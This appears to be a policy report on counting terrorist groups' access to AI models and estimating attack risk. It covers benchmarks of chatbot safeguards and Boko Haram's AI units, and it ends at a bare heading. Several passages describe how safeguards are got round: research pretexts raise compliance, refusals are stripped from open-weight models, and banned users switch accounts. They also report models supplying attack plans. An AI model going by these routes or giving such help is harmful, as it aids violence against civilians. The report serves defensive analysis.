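# Terrorist Groups' Access to AI Models: How to Count It and What It Says About the Risk of Attack

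## What the measure is and why it is wanted

Terrorist groups are non-state organisations that use violence against civilians for political, religious or ideological ends. Some of them now use AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and governments and AI companies want to know how this affects the risk of attack. A natural approach is to count the groups that can use such models and watch whether the number grows. The open questions are how much more likely an attack becomes if more groups can use AI models, and whether anyone can measure the number of such groups.

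Researchers who study the risk could use such a number, because they now mostly have to assume it. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine how civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts below the great-power level might contribute to catastrophic terrorism as AI improves. Every pathway in their analysis depends on non-state groups obtaining sufficiently capable systems. They say so, and they decline to forecast when it will happen. If AI spreads to such groups more slowly than they assume, the effects they describe will come later or be smaller. Researchers could use a good count of groups with access to check that assumption.

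### Language models and how people reach them

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by processing a very large amount of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. The program starts as a network of simple units with adjustable connections. It processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm changes the strength of the connections when the program makes mistakes. Those strengths are numbers, called the model's "weights", and they hold what it has learned. Developers later use human ratings and further examples to make the answers more useful and to train the model to decline dangerous requests. The finished model can translate, summarise research, write code and answer follow-up questions. If developers connect it to a web browser and other tools, it can also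 work as an "agent", carrying out a string of steps with little supervision.

The ways of accessing a model differ mainly in how much of its use the developer can see. Most people use an app or a website, either for free or with a paid account that allows heavier use. Programmers can also connect their own software to the model through an interface called an API. In both cases the model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can inspect requests, block answers and close accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users then run the model on their own or rented computers, where the developer can't see what they do with it.

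Safeguards are the developer's means of stopping harmful use: trained refusals, filters that scan questions and answers, account monitoring, and bans. A casual user with a dangerous request will mostly be refused, but a persistent one may get around the refusal. Bengio and colleagues mention a project that collected over 60,000 successful attempts to make leading models break their developers' rules, although they also find that this has become harder to do. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. "Viable" here describes only the plans on paper, since nobody had to find the materials or keep the plot secret. Still, the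 finding makes it hard to assume that refusals will reliably keep terrorists from getting help.

Open-weight models make access even harder to control. Users can remove the safeguards by retraining the model, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that they were less than a year behind the leading closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind as of 3 December, counting the days an open-weight model took to reach a score that a closed model had already set. The two estimates rest on different tests, so the size of the change is uncertain. General scores are also weak evidence of how much a model could help with violence, and the largest models need far more hardware than a phone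 or laptop. Still, these figures suggest that safeguards on closed models delay access to similar capabilities by some months rather than prevent it permanently.

Getting an answer from a model also doesn't mean that the answer helps. "Uplift" is how much AI increases a person's or group's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using other tools. If a bomb-maker already knew the instructions or could have found them with a search engine, the chatbot's uplift is close to zero, even if the transcript looks alarming. Researchers try to measure uplift by giving some participants a model and others only the internet, then comparing how they do. In studies of weapons, they usually have to use a harmless stand-in task for legal and safety reasons. They still disagree about whether novices gain most, because they have the most to learn, or experts do, because they know what to ask and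 can tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Actors, attempts, successes, harm

A simple product connects these ideas to the risk of attack:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = n \times a \times p \times h$$

Here $n$ is the number of actors. The attempt rate $a$ is the expected number of serious attempts at a given kind of attack, per actor per year. The success probability $p$ is the chance that an attempt, once begun, ends in a completed attack, and $h$ is the average harm from a completed attack, for instance in deaths. Kempkey and colleagues use nearly the same product, except that their attempt rate covers all actors together. So does *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), where the first term is the yearly number of attacks attempted. Splitting that term into a number of actors and a rate for each gives the count of groups a place of its own. (In its biological example, *Harmonizing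 AI Safety Thresholds* assigns no value to the yearly number at all.)

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 50 groups. Each makes a serious attempt at a certain kind of bombing once every ten years on average, one attempt in five succeeds, and a successful attack kills ten people. The expected result is one successful attack and ten deaths a year (50 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 10). If 20 of the groups then gain access to an AI model that raises their success probability from 20% to 30% and changes nothing else, the expected result rises to 1.2 successful attacks and twelve deaths a year.

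The number of groups in the world has not moved. It is still 50. What the count of groups with access supplies is a different quantity, the number of groups to which the uplift applies. Call it $k$, and write $a'$ and $p'$ for the attempt rate and success probability of a group that has access. The extra harm is then

$$k \times (a'p' - ap) \times h$$

which in the example is 20 × 0.01 × 10 = 2. If the bracket is zero, because AI adds nothing to what the groups could already do, then $k$ can be as large as you like and the risk stays where it was. The attempt rate sits inside the bracket because AI might change that too. Kempkey and colleagues expect help with planning to raise both terms, by drawing in people who would otherwise not have tried and by improving the plans of those who would. They are careful to add that their judgements concern the direction of the change and not its size.

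*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats an attack's probability of success as the product of the chances of getting through each stage. Doubling the chance at one stage therefore doubles the probability of success. But if another stage, which AI does not help with, has a chance of one in a thousand, the probability of success stays below one in a thousand.

The example also assumed that all groups are alike. If the total is still five attempts a year but the 20 groups with access make all of them, there are five extra deaths a year. If those 20 groups never attempt this kind of attack, even with access, there are none. The same count of 20 is therefore compatible with zero, two or five extra deaths a year, depending on which groups have access.

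Early writing on the subject tended to overlook whether the people gaining access wanted to cause harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treated the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to make the pathogen. That holds only if each additional person is as likely to try as the last. *Dark Speculation* (2025), drawing on the writer Holden Karnofsky, gives a better account of biological weapons. It says that the people who know how to make one and the people who want to use one hardly overlap, and the worry is that AI could give the necessary skills to those who want to use one. On this view, the number to watch is how many people belong to both groups, which does not change when people with no wish to harm anyone gain access.

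### Three kinds of biological attack

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are grouped as CBRN. Biological weapons are central to the argument about AI, but the term covers attacks that have rather little in common. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) distinguishes, among other categories, toxins and similar agents that fall short of mass destruction, weaponised bacteria such as anthrax, and pathogens that could start an epidemic.

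Toxins are poisons that living things produce, such as ricin. They do not multiply, so they harm only the people they reach directly. Crude poisoning with ordinary germs belongs at the same level. In 1984 followers of the Rajneesh movement contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella; about 750 people fell ill and nobody died. Attacks of this sort take the least skill and organisation, and for most purposes they can be expected to do no more harm than a conventional bombing, and often less.

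Anthrax, a bacterium that causes severe disease when inhaled, can kill many more people, but it almost never spreads from person to person. The number of victims therefore depends on how much the attacker can produce and how many people it reaches. Producing large amounts and exposing many people are both difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attempted an anthrax attack in 1993 and failed. In the FBI's view, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from a scientist at an army research laboratory, whose background is not typical of terrorist recruits.

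A contagious pathogen spreads from person to person, so the harm no longer depends on the quantity released. Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic once it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. For a deliberate release that causes an epidemic, Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Nobody has carried out such an attack. The usual explanation is that it is technically very hard and that few people try, partly because it is so hard. Attackers also can't control the spread, so a group with a population to protect would be exposing its own people.

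These differences change how much a small uplift matters. If an attack would kill 2.5 million people, an extra one-in-a-million chance of it each year adds 2.5 expected deaths a year, more than all 20 groups added in the bombing example. So AI could matter a great deal by making the rarest kind of attack slightly more likely, even if the number of poisonings and bombings barely changed. It could also make ordinary bombers more competent without making an epidemic more likely. A single figure for "groups with access" cannot distinguish these two cases.

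How much AI could help with the harder kinds of attack depends on what has held attackers back so far. European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* attributes the crudeness of past chemical and biological attacks mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge, which a language model might supply. The case of Aum Shinrikyo casts some doubt on that explanation. The cult had tens of thousands of followers, recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Yet its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, a crowded and enclosed space, killed 13 people. The case doesn't quite settle the matter, because a crude delivery method limited the casualties, and that too may have reflected a lack of knowledge. But money and trained people were evidently not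 enough, and access to a chatbot seems unlikely to achieve more on its own.

### Almost every group has access already

In the weakest sense, which can be called nominal access, a group has access if its members could use a model whenever they chose. By that standard, almost every group has access. Bengio and colleagues report that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI at the beginning of 2026, and a phone is enough to join them. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, offered 368,944 text-generation models for download on 26 May 2026, according to Byman and Subrahmanian in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. Many of these models are modified copies of one another, so the figure overstates the choice. Byman and Subrahmanian also observe that terrorist groups seldom invent technology and usually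 adopt what is already commercial and widespread, as chatbots are.

If nearly every group counts as having access, the count has little room to rise, and it treats a group in which one member once used AI to translate a leaflet the same as Boko Haram, whose former members told Juelich that they began using AI years ago. A useful count has to grade access. A group would have effective access if it could get useful answers to harmful requests despite the safeguards. Its use would be organised if it had assigned people, devices, accounts or training to using AI. Both are much harder to observe than a phone signal, but unlike nominal access, they can differ between groups and change from year to year.

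Even with a well-graded count, readers need to know what each group wants and what it can do. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS, and most groups have shown little interest in mass-casualty biology. One reason, according to Kempkey and colleagues, is that a group that relies on a local population for recruits and money risks losing both if it kills indiscriminately. For such a group, better access to AI mainly affects the bombings and shootings it already carries out. CSIS worries more about biological attacks by cults and nihilistic individuals with no community to answer to. Some of these are lone actors, meaning people or very small cells that plan violence without direction from any organisation, so a count of groups leaves them out.

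## What counts as a group and what counts as access

Nobody keeps a complete list of the world's terrorist groups. Governments keep lists for legal purposes, mainly to freeze money and prosecute supporters, and researchers keep databases to study violence. The shortest of these has about twenty groups and the longest has more than 3,000 names, so a claim like "half of all terrorist groups use AI" means little until the reader knows which list it is based on.

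### Official lists and research databases

The US State Department's list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations is the most influential. Many other countries' lists follow it, according to a worldwide comparison cited by ICCT (2025), a research centre in The Hague. US law lets the Secretary of State list a foreign organisation if it threatens US citizens or national security and either engages in terrorism or has the capability and intent to do so. A purely American militia therefore can't appear on the list, however violent it is.

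The list had roughly 70 entries at the start of 2025. By September, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had added 14, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025), and ICCT calls this the biggest expansion since the list began. Many of the additions were drug cartels and other criminal organisations, a step that the US Treasury's *2026 NTFRA* (2026), an assessment of terrorist financing, describes as unprecedented. Cartels mostly want profit, so a definition that requires a political, religious or ideological aim would exclude most of them. They had also existed for years before they were listed, so a count of terrorist groups taken straight from the list would have grown by about a fifth in under nine months, mostly because US policy changed.

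The British list is wider in a different way, because the Home Secretary may ban an organisation that only promotes or encourages terrorism, and the legal definition of terrorism includes serious damage to property. The government page *Proscribed terrorist groups or organisations* (2025) sets out these criteria. Gaydio's *Palestine Action is still proscribed despite court win* reports that the list had 84 organisations in February 2026, plus 14 in Northern Ireland banned under earlier law. One of the 84 is Palestine Action, a protest group known for damaging property linked to the arms trade. There is little reason to include it in a study of whether AI makes mass killing easier, even though it belongs in a count of organisations banned in Britain.

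The EU list is much shorter, with a little over twenty groups and entities in 2025, partly because the member states have to agree on each one. The United Nations has no general list because its members have never agreed on a definition of terrorism. When people refer to a UN list, they usually mean the Security Council's, which covers only Islamic State, al-Qaeda and those linked to them. It has close to 90 entities, including some charities and businesses that moved money. A far-right or separatist group with no link to Islamic State or al-Qaeda can't be on it.

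Researchers start from attacks instead. The Global Terrorism Database, which the University of Maryland maintains, includes an incident if someone other than a state intentionally used or threatened violence and the act met at least two of three conditions: it had a political, economic, religious or social goal, it was meant to influence people beyond the immediate victims, and it fell outside legitimate warfare. The database has more than 3,000 perpetrator names since 1970. Many belong to groups that attacked once or twice and disappeared, and some are only generic labels for unidentified militants. Other datasets, such as Extended Data on Terrorist Groups, follow several hundred organisations and note when each began and ended, so researchers can count the groups active in a given year. Extended Data on Terrorist Groups stops in 2016, six years before ChatGPT came out, so it can help in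 deciding what to count as a group, but counting current groups requires another source.

### How the total moves

Even when an analyst uses a single list, the total depends on how she counts affiliates. The US lists Islamic State and several of its regional branches separately, so the movement can count as one group or about ten. In January 2026 the US designated three branches of the Muslim Brotherhood, according to *Specially Designated Global Terrorist*, a page from the Washington think tank FDD. Only some US lists include the Brotherhood's branches, and they don't all include the same ones, so the movement could add zero to three groups to a total.

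For AI, it seems best to count a branch separately if it has its own leaders and money and chooses its own attacks. A media team in one branch is then evidence about that branch and not about nine others. Boko Haram's two factions, which fight each other, easily meet this standard. The drawback is that if one branch writes a guide to using chatbots and sends it to the others, separate entries will make one event look like ten independent ones, so the links between branches need recording too.

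Dormant groups inflate a total because governments are slow to remove them from their lists. The CIA's *Terrorist Organizations* still lists the Abdallah Azzam Brigades, which bombed the Iranian embassy in Beirut, although the group was down to an estimated few dozen members in 2021. The US has taken 21 organisations off its list over the years, according to Legit.ng's *US Delists 21 Organizations Previously Designated as Foreign Terrorist Organization, Gives Reason*. Governments sometimes remove groups for reasons other than decline. The US delisted Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham in July 2025, after its leaders had become the government of Syria.

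State-backed forces are harder to classify. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have been on the US list since 2019, but they are part of a state's armed forces, so any definition that requires a non-state group excludes them. Hezbollah is not part of a state, but it gets weapons and money from Iran, which could also provide computers, trained staff and AI models. If Hezbollah turned out to have excellent access to AI, that might reflect Iran's help more than what a group could manage without a sponsor. It makes sense to count sponsored groups but mark them, so that readers can exclude them.

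An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Removing 12 criminal organisations and one state force from a list of 80 entries leaves 67. Merging 20 branches into four movements reduces the list to 51, and setting aside nine dormant groups reduces it to 42. If 12 of those 42 groups have staff who work with AI, they make up 15% of the original list and 29% of the final one. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because the list changed.

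All of these totals leave out lone actors. The US Treasury counts individual extremists who pay for their own attacks among the significant threats to the United States, and AI may matter more to them than to organisations because they have nobody else to ask. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, says some lone actors now turn to ChatGPT for the support that Islamic State's "virtual planners" used to give. These planners were members in conflict zones who contacted sympathisers abroad and urged them to attack. If he is right, a group could lose influence over its sympathisers while the danger from them stayed the same or grew.

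It is reasonable to count organisations individually and lone actors by their plots, and to keep the two totals separate. Counting each lone actor as a group of one would not help, since nobody knows how many people are considering an attack, and any guess would far exceed the number of groups. The expected-harm formula can be used without that number because it multiplies the number of actors by the attempt rate, and for lone actors the product, attempts per year, is easier to observe than either factor. Arrests, failed plots and completed attacks give a rough figure for it.

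### Grading access

Drones offer a precedent for counting groups by technology. *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024) reports that at least 65 violent non-state actors were able to deploy drones by 2023. Drone use is fairly easy to document because drones leave wreckage and groups like to publish the footage. A conversation with a chatbot leaves no public trace, and "able to deploy" has no obvious equivalent for a tool that almost anyone can open on a phone. The following scale splits access into six levels.

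| Level | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal access | Members could use a model if they chose to | Phones, internet coverage and available chatbots where the group operates |
| Individual use | A member has used a model for the group's purposes, on his own initiative | Chat logs on a seized phone, or an account that a developer has traced to a member |
| Organised use | The group has assigned people, devices, accounts or training to AI | Internal instructions, spending records, a training course, or matching accounts from several former members |
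| Effective access to a capable model | The group can get useful answers to harmful requests despite safeguards | Logs that include the answers, graded by specialists |
| Open-weight model without safeguards | The group runs such a model, or has steady use of one that somebody else runs | Model files on a seized computer able to run them, or payments to a hosting service |
| Restricted frontier model | The group can use a model that its developer keeps in-house or gives only to vetted customers | A developer or intelligence service finds a misused account, a stolen login, an insider or stolen weights |

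The levels aren't strictly ordered. A group's media office might use a chatbot every day to translate propaganda, which is organised use, without ever getting a useful answer to a harmful question. A single member of another group might have a stripped model on a laptop without the leaders knowing. A careful count would therefore record how organised a group's use is separately from what it can get from a model, rather than give each group one score.

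Individual and organised use are also hard to separate in practice. DW reports that Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, a company that counters online extremism and is unrelated to the Chinese AI developer, described extremists on messaging channels who shared prompts and conversation links and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. These people were coordinating, but many of them are supporters rather than members, and nobody has shown that a group's leaders told them to do it. Their activity is good evidence of individual use, but to call it organised use, one would want to see a group decide on it, pay for it or teach it.

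A developer's release policy is probably a better guide to whether a model is restricted than the US category of "covered frontier model". An executive order of June 2026 tells agencies to work out when a model should fall into that category, based on its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model could fall below that threshold and still be very good at planning an ambush.

Effective access is the hardest level to establish. Chat logs from real groups are rare, and when police or developers have them, they seldom publish the model's answers. Researchers can instead send harmful requests to models and measure how often they get something useful. These tests show how hard a group would have to work to get effective access, but not whether any group has it.

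### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, published the first large test of this kind on 1 July 2026. Its director describes the design in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026). The researchers drew up a taxonomy of 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, from developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Two of the open-weight models were stripped copies that third parties had made and put online for anyone to download. Each test was a single written question, with no follow-up and no second try after a refusal. The researchers wrote three versions of each request, which differed only in the purpose the user gave: openly harmful, none in particular, or research.

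DW puts the size of the test at more than 2,300 requests, while Tech Against Terrorism's press release, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), gives almost 2,500 prompts, which could easily be read as 2,500 for each model. Hadley makes clear that nearly 2,500 is the total number of graded responses from all 27 models. Spread evenly, that is about 90 responses per model, or some 30 different requests in three versions each, which is hardly more than one request for each type of misuse. The overall averages are based on plenty of responses, but a claim about how one model handles a particular topic would be based on very few.

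About a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker real help, with weapons or with plans to kill many people, that a normal web search would not have turned up. The researchers judged this by having software run equivalent web searches, putting together what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and grading the difference. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content, so counting answers that open with a refusal would make the models look much safer than they are. Since 43% of responses weren't full refusals and about a third were useful, roughly one in ten probably cooperated to some degree without being much use.

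Models complied with 17% of requests when the user announced a harmful purpose and with 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was the same. DW compares the 42% with the overall figure of 32%, which makes the effect of the stated reason look smaller than it was. For models that still have their safeguards, the effect may have been larger than the official figures suggest, because the two stripped copies complied with nearly everything whatever the reason. If the averages include those copies and give every model equal weight, compliance among the other 25 models rose from about 11% to about 38%. A real terrorist has no reason to be honest about his purpose, so the rate for claimed research is more relevant to effective access.

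Refusals also varied by topic. According to Tech Against Terrorism, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection and about planning with AI agents. Hadley suggests that developers built safeguards around the questions they expected, which seems plausible. A group may well have effective access for one task and not for another, so "effective access" should be defined for a specific task.

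Closed models were not consistently safer than open-weight ones. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The two Mistral models did worst apart from the stripped copies. However, the sample included only four closed models, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the public can easily find, and nine gave accurate and actionable instructions. Because the category combines explosives with biological weapons, these figures don't show how many models can help someone make a biological weapon. Both figures also include any model that gave even one such answer, so a longer test would raise them even if the models stayed the same.

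Hadley argues that every figure is a lower bound, because a real user would rephrase and ask again. This is convincing for the tested topics but less clear for terrorist misuse in general, since the researchers chose which 26 types to test, and models might do better or worse on the other 126. More importantly, the benchmark grades only text, while uplift also depends on whether a person can follow the text, get the materials and avoid arrest. No one in this test tried to act on the answers. Hadley also has a stake in the result, as founder of the organisation, which offers to help developers with their testing.

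Other tests had similar results. In March 2026 the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published an investigation in which investigators posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and asked ten popular chatbots for help with violent attacks. Eight of the ten helped, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026). All four chatbots in the Government Accountability Office's tests also helped. The methods differ too much to compare the rates, but for many kinds of conventional violence, safeguards on public chatbots seem to be only an inconvenience to a patient group.

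### Stripped models and the October results

The two stripped copies in the July test complied with 89% and 100% of requests. In October, Tech Against Terrorism gave new results to CBS News, which reported them in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). The researchers had tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests, and three in five models failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

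The July figure of one third is a share of answers, while the October figure of three fifths is a share of models, under a rule that fails a model for a single answer, so the difference between them doesn't show an increase. The October figure also depends on how many copies with their safeguards removed were in the sample, because all of them failed. Comparing the same model with and without safeguards is more informative. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 without them, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). The researchers also found more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised uncensored or unprotected models.

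So a group that wants a model that will not refuse can download one, but the model may not be very capable. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a weak model may give confident answers that are wrong. Hadley notes that removing refusals can also make a model perform worse. The largest open-weight models are far more capable, but one with 2.8 trillion parameters (adjustable connections) is too big for home hardware. Hadley regards this as a temporary obstacle, because somebody with the right equipment could run a copy with its refusals removed and sell accounts. That would remove most of the difference in access between a group with its own servers and a group with only a phone.

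There is little sign so far that groups have adopted this. The Express Tribune reports that the October research found only one sign of extremists using any of the tested models, a chatbot. This is weak evidence that groups aren't using them, since a model that runs on a private computer has no provider who could notice. But the finding does mean that the count of 29,000 repositories measures supply, and an analyst can't derive a number of groups from it.

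### Why access needs a date and a model

A group that began using a chatbot in 2023 and one that began in 2026 both "have access to AI", but they started with very different tools. A useful count therefore has to specify a level of capability and a date. Let $k(c,t)$ be the number of groups that have, on date $t$, effective access to a model with at least capability $c$ at the task in question. This is the $k$ in the expected-harm formula, with capability and date made explicit. On a given date, $k$ falls as $c$ rises, because fewer groups can get access to better models. For a fixed $c$, it tends to rise over time, even if the groups do nothing new.

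Open-weight models are the main reason. Suppose a closed model first reaches capability $c$ at time $t_0$, and open-weight models follow after a lag of $L$. Until $t_0 + L$, only groups that can get past the closed model's safeguards count. After that, so does any group that can run a copy of the open-weight model with its safeguards removed. If five groups can get past the closed model's safeguards, and those five plus 25 others can run the modified copy, then $k$ jumps from 5 to 30 on the day somebody removes the new model's safeguards, even though no group has recruited anyone or bought a computer.

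The most recent estimate of $L$ is Raschka's, from December 2026, of 93 days. The estimate of under a year, from the start of 2026, is a cautious upper figure. On the shorter estimate, a capability that appears in a closed model in January would be available for download in about April. But these are lags in general ability, and the lag for a particular task can be longer. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI compared Kimi K3, the predecessor of the current leading open-weight model, with closed models on a simulated cyberattack of 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, according to Hadley. Nobody has published a comparable lag for planning a bombing or making a pathogen, which a count of terrorist groups would need.

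The type of access also determines how long evidence of it stays valid. The Chinese developer Moonshot offered K3 as a service from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. A group that used the service in those eleven days could have lost it through a ban, but one that downloaded the weights afterwards can keep them for good. So an account banned in March doesn't show that a group still had access in December, while a file downloaded in March very likely does, though to what would by then be an older model.

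## Which groups are known to use AI

Terrorist groups rarely announce how they use AI. Outsiders learn about it from former members, the companies that run the models, and researchers who follow propaganda and online forums. All of these sources miss a lot. Propaganda videos don't show researchers what a bomb-maker asks a chatbot, and a company that can read the question may not know who is asking.

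### Former members of Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in north-eastern Nigeria. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), aligned with Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). In July 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published Antonia Juelich's study of both. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Few researchers could have obtained these interviews. Juelich had studied the movement for almost a decade and still had to build a lot of trust before people would talk, as she explained in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

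According to these accounts, outsiders taught the groups to use AI. A former commander described a workshop where foreign instructors, whom members called "the white guys", showed dozens of them how to use chatbots on specially prepared laptops. The instructors were probably members of the wider Islamic State network, according to *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026). ISWAP received such training repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, and one session included 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across its territory. The trainers also set up accounts and helped with problems afterwards. Former members of JAS said that different jihadist contacts had trained their faction.

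Both factions then set up AI units. ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts each unit at five to 20 people, and the leaders staffed them with trusted bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers, according to CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*. The units questioned the models, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained others. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek as the tools. This use is organised and would continue after the loss of any one member.

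Juelich said in a podcast that only commanders of middle rank and above may use the models (Byman, Bacon and Juelich 2026, *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence*). The leaders rely heavily on coercion and don't trust their foot soldiers, whose use of phones and the internet they also restrict. An ordinary fighter has to send questions to a commander or the AI unit and wait for the answer. This matters for counting because a whole faction can benefit from AI that only a few people use. If soldiers captured ten ordinary fighters and searched their belongings, they would probably find no trace of AI use.

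The units answered questions before, during and after operations. Fighters who captured an unfamiliar weapon used to wait for advice from contacts abroad, but now a commander asks a chatbot. Former members also said AI had helped the group make more powerful explosives and work out how motorcycles could jump the trenches around army bases. One recalled that the group had sent 200 fighters on an operation and lost 60, and later learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough.

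The models sometimes invented facts, and people died in experiments with explosives that had apparently followed a model's instructions. Juelich could not establish whether the instructions were wrong or people had carried them out badly. Refusals and account suspensions also hindered users, although trained users often got round them or switched to another account or another company's model. If these reports are right, both factions had effective access to the models of the time for at least some violent tasks.

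All of this evidence comes from what 27 people remembered and were willing to say. Juelich interviewed each of them about twice on average, which gave a chance to catch inconsistencies but did not add witnesses. Members of two rival factions described similar units and training, which makes their accounts more credible because they had little reason to agree on a story. But former members may exaggerate how sophisticated their group was. They may also credit AI with things that the foreign trainers taught them, because the trainers and the chatbots arrived at the same time.

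The study doesn't measure how much AI improved either faction's capabilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS quotes a passage that seems to go further, in which several improvements together "enabled complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks". But ISWAP also had foreign help with its drones and had researched them on the ordinary internet. According to Juelich, AI supplied the specific answers that the group still lacked. Even if AI filled those last gaps, the group's other sources may have contributed more.

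Juelich didn't test whether the same methods would defeat current safeguards either. Most of the use she documented dates from 2024, and AI companies replied that their safeguards had improved since then. She accepts that some have, but argues that users can still get round the latest models' safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism's tests in July and October 2026 support her argument for public models in general, but they don't show that Boko Haram could still get what it got from Claude or ChatGPT in 2024.

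Accounts of the study disagree on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. Juelich wrote in December 2026 that she did them in summer 2025 and early 2026. The earlier years are the period the former members talked about, from 2023 to about mid-2025. Some were therefore recalling events two or three years old, and the commander who described the workshop could date it only to 2023 or 2024.

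### What an AI company can see

An AI company has the conversations themselves, so its evidence doesn't depend on anybody's memory, but it often doesn't know who the user is. A case from Anthropic shows both points. It appears in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026.

A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for weapons. The cell had three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic says that they used Claude in place of human software engineers. They test-fired a rocket, but the test seems to have failed, because within hours they asked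 Claude what had gone wrong.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all of them, so the cell had effective access for at least part of its work. The company banned the accounts it could link to the cell, but by then the cell had used them to build a simulation toolkit that runs offline and doesn't need Claude, so the cell kept the toolkit after the ban.

Anthropic says the cell was in Yemen but doesn't name the organisation behind it. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* also notes the missing names. Anthropic was more specific in other cases, tying a Russian espionage operation to a hacking group known as Midnight Blizzard and linking one Chinese user to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences.

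The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that the US lists as terrorist, are the obvious suspects. They control most of northern Yemen and have fired long-range missiles at Israel, and anyone else developing a ballistic missile there would very likely need their consent. This is an inference from geography, and even if it is correct, the case would be weak evidence of what a small group could do with the same chatbot, because the Houthis run a territory with an arms industry and, like Hezbollah, have Iran's help.

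Anthropic's cases are also a poor guide to how many groups use its models, because the company chose them for being notable or new and warns that they aren't typical. It describes the users as suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals, but doesn't list terrorist organisations as a category.

A company also can't track users who move to a competitor or run their own model. One of the Chinese weapons developers in Anthropic's report ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. Boko Haram's units kept accounts with several companies and compared the answers, so each company would have seen only some of the questions, and those came from accounts with no obvious connection to Nigeria's insurgency.

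Company records could still confirm or correct much of what Juelich heard. Anthropic's September report can't, because it covers a later period than her interviews. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered questions from the Washington Examiner about the study, but in the replies it printed, they described their rules and safeguards and did not say whether either had ever found Boko Haram's accounts. OpenAI and Google also publish misuse reports, which in 2024 and 2025 dealt mainly with state-linked hackers, influence campaigns and fraud. The former members named tools from six companies. If any one of those companies announced that it had found the accounts, the case would no longer depend on interviews alone.

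### Propaganda and forums

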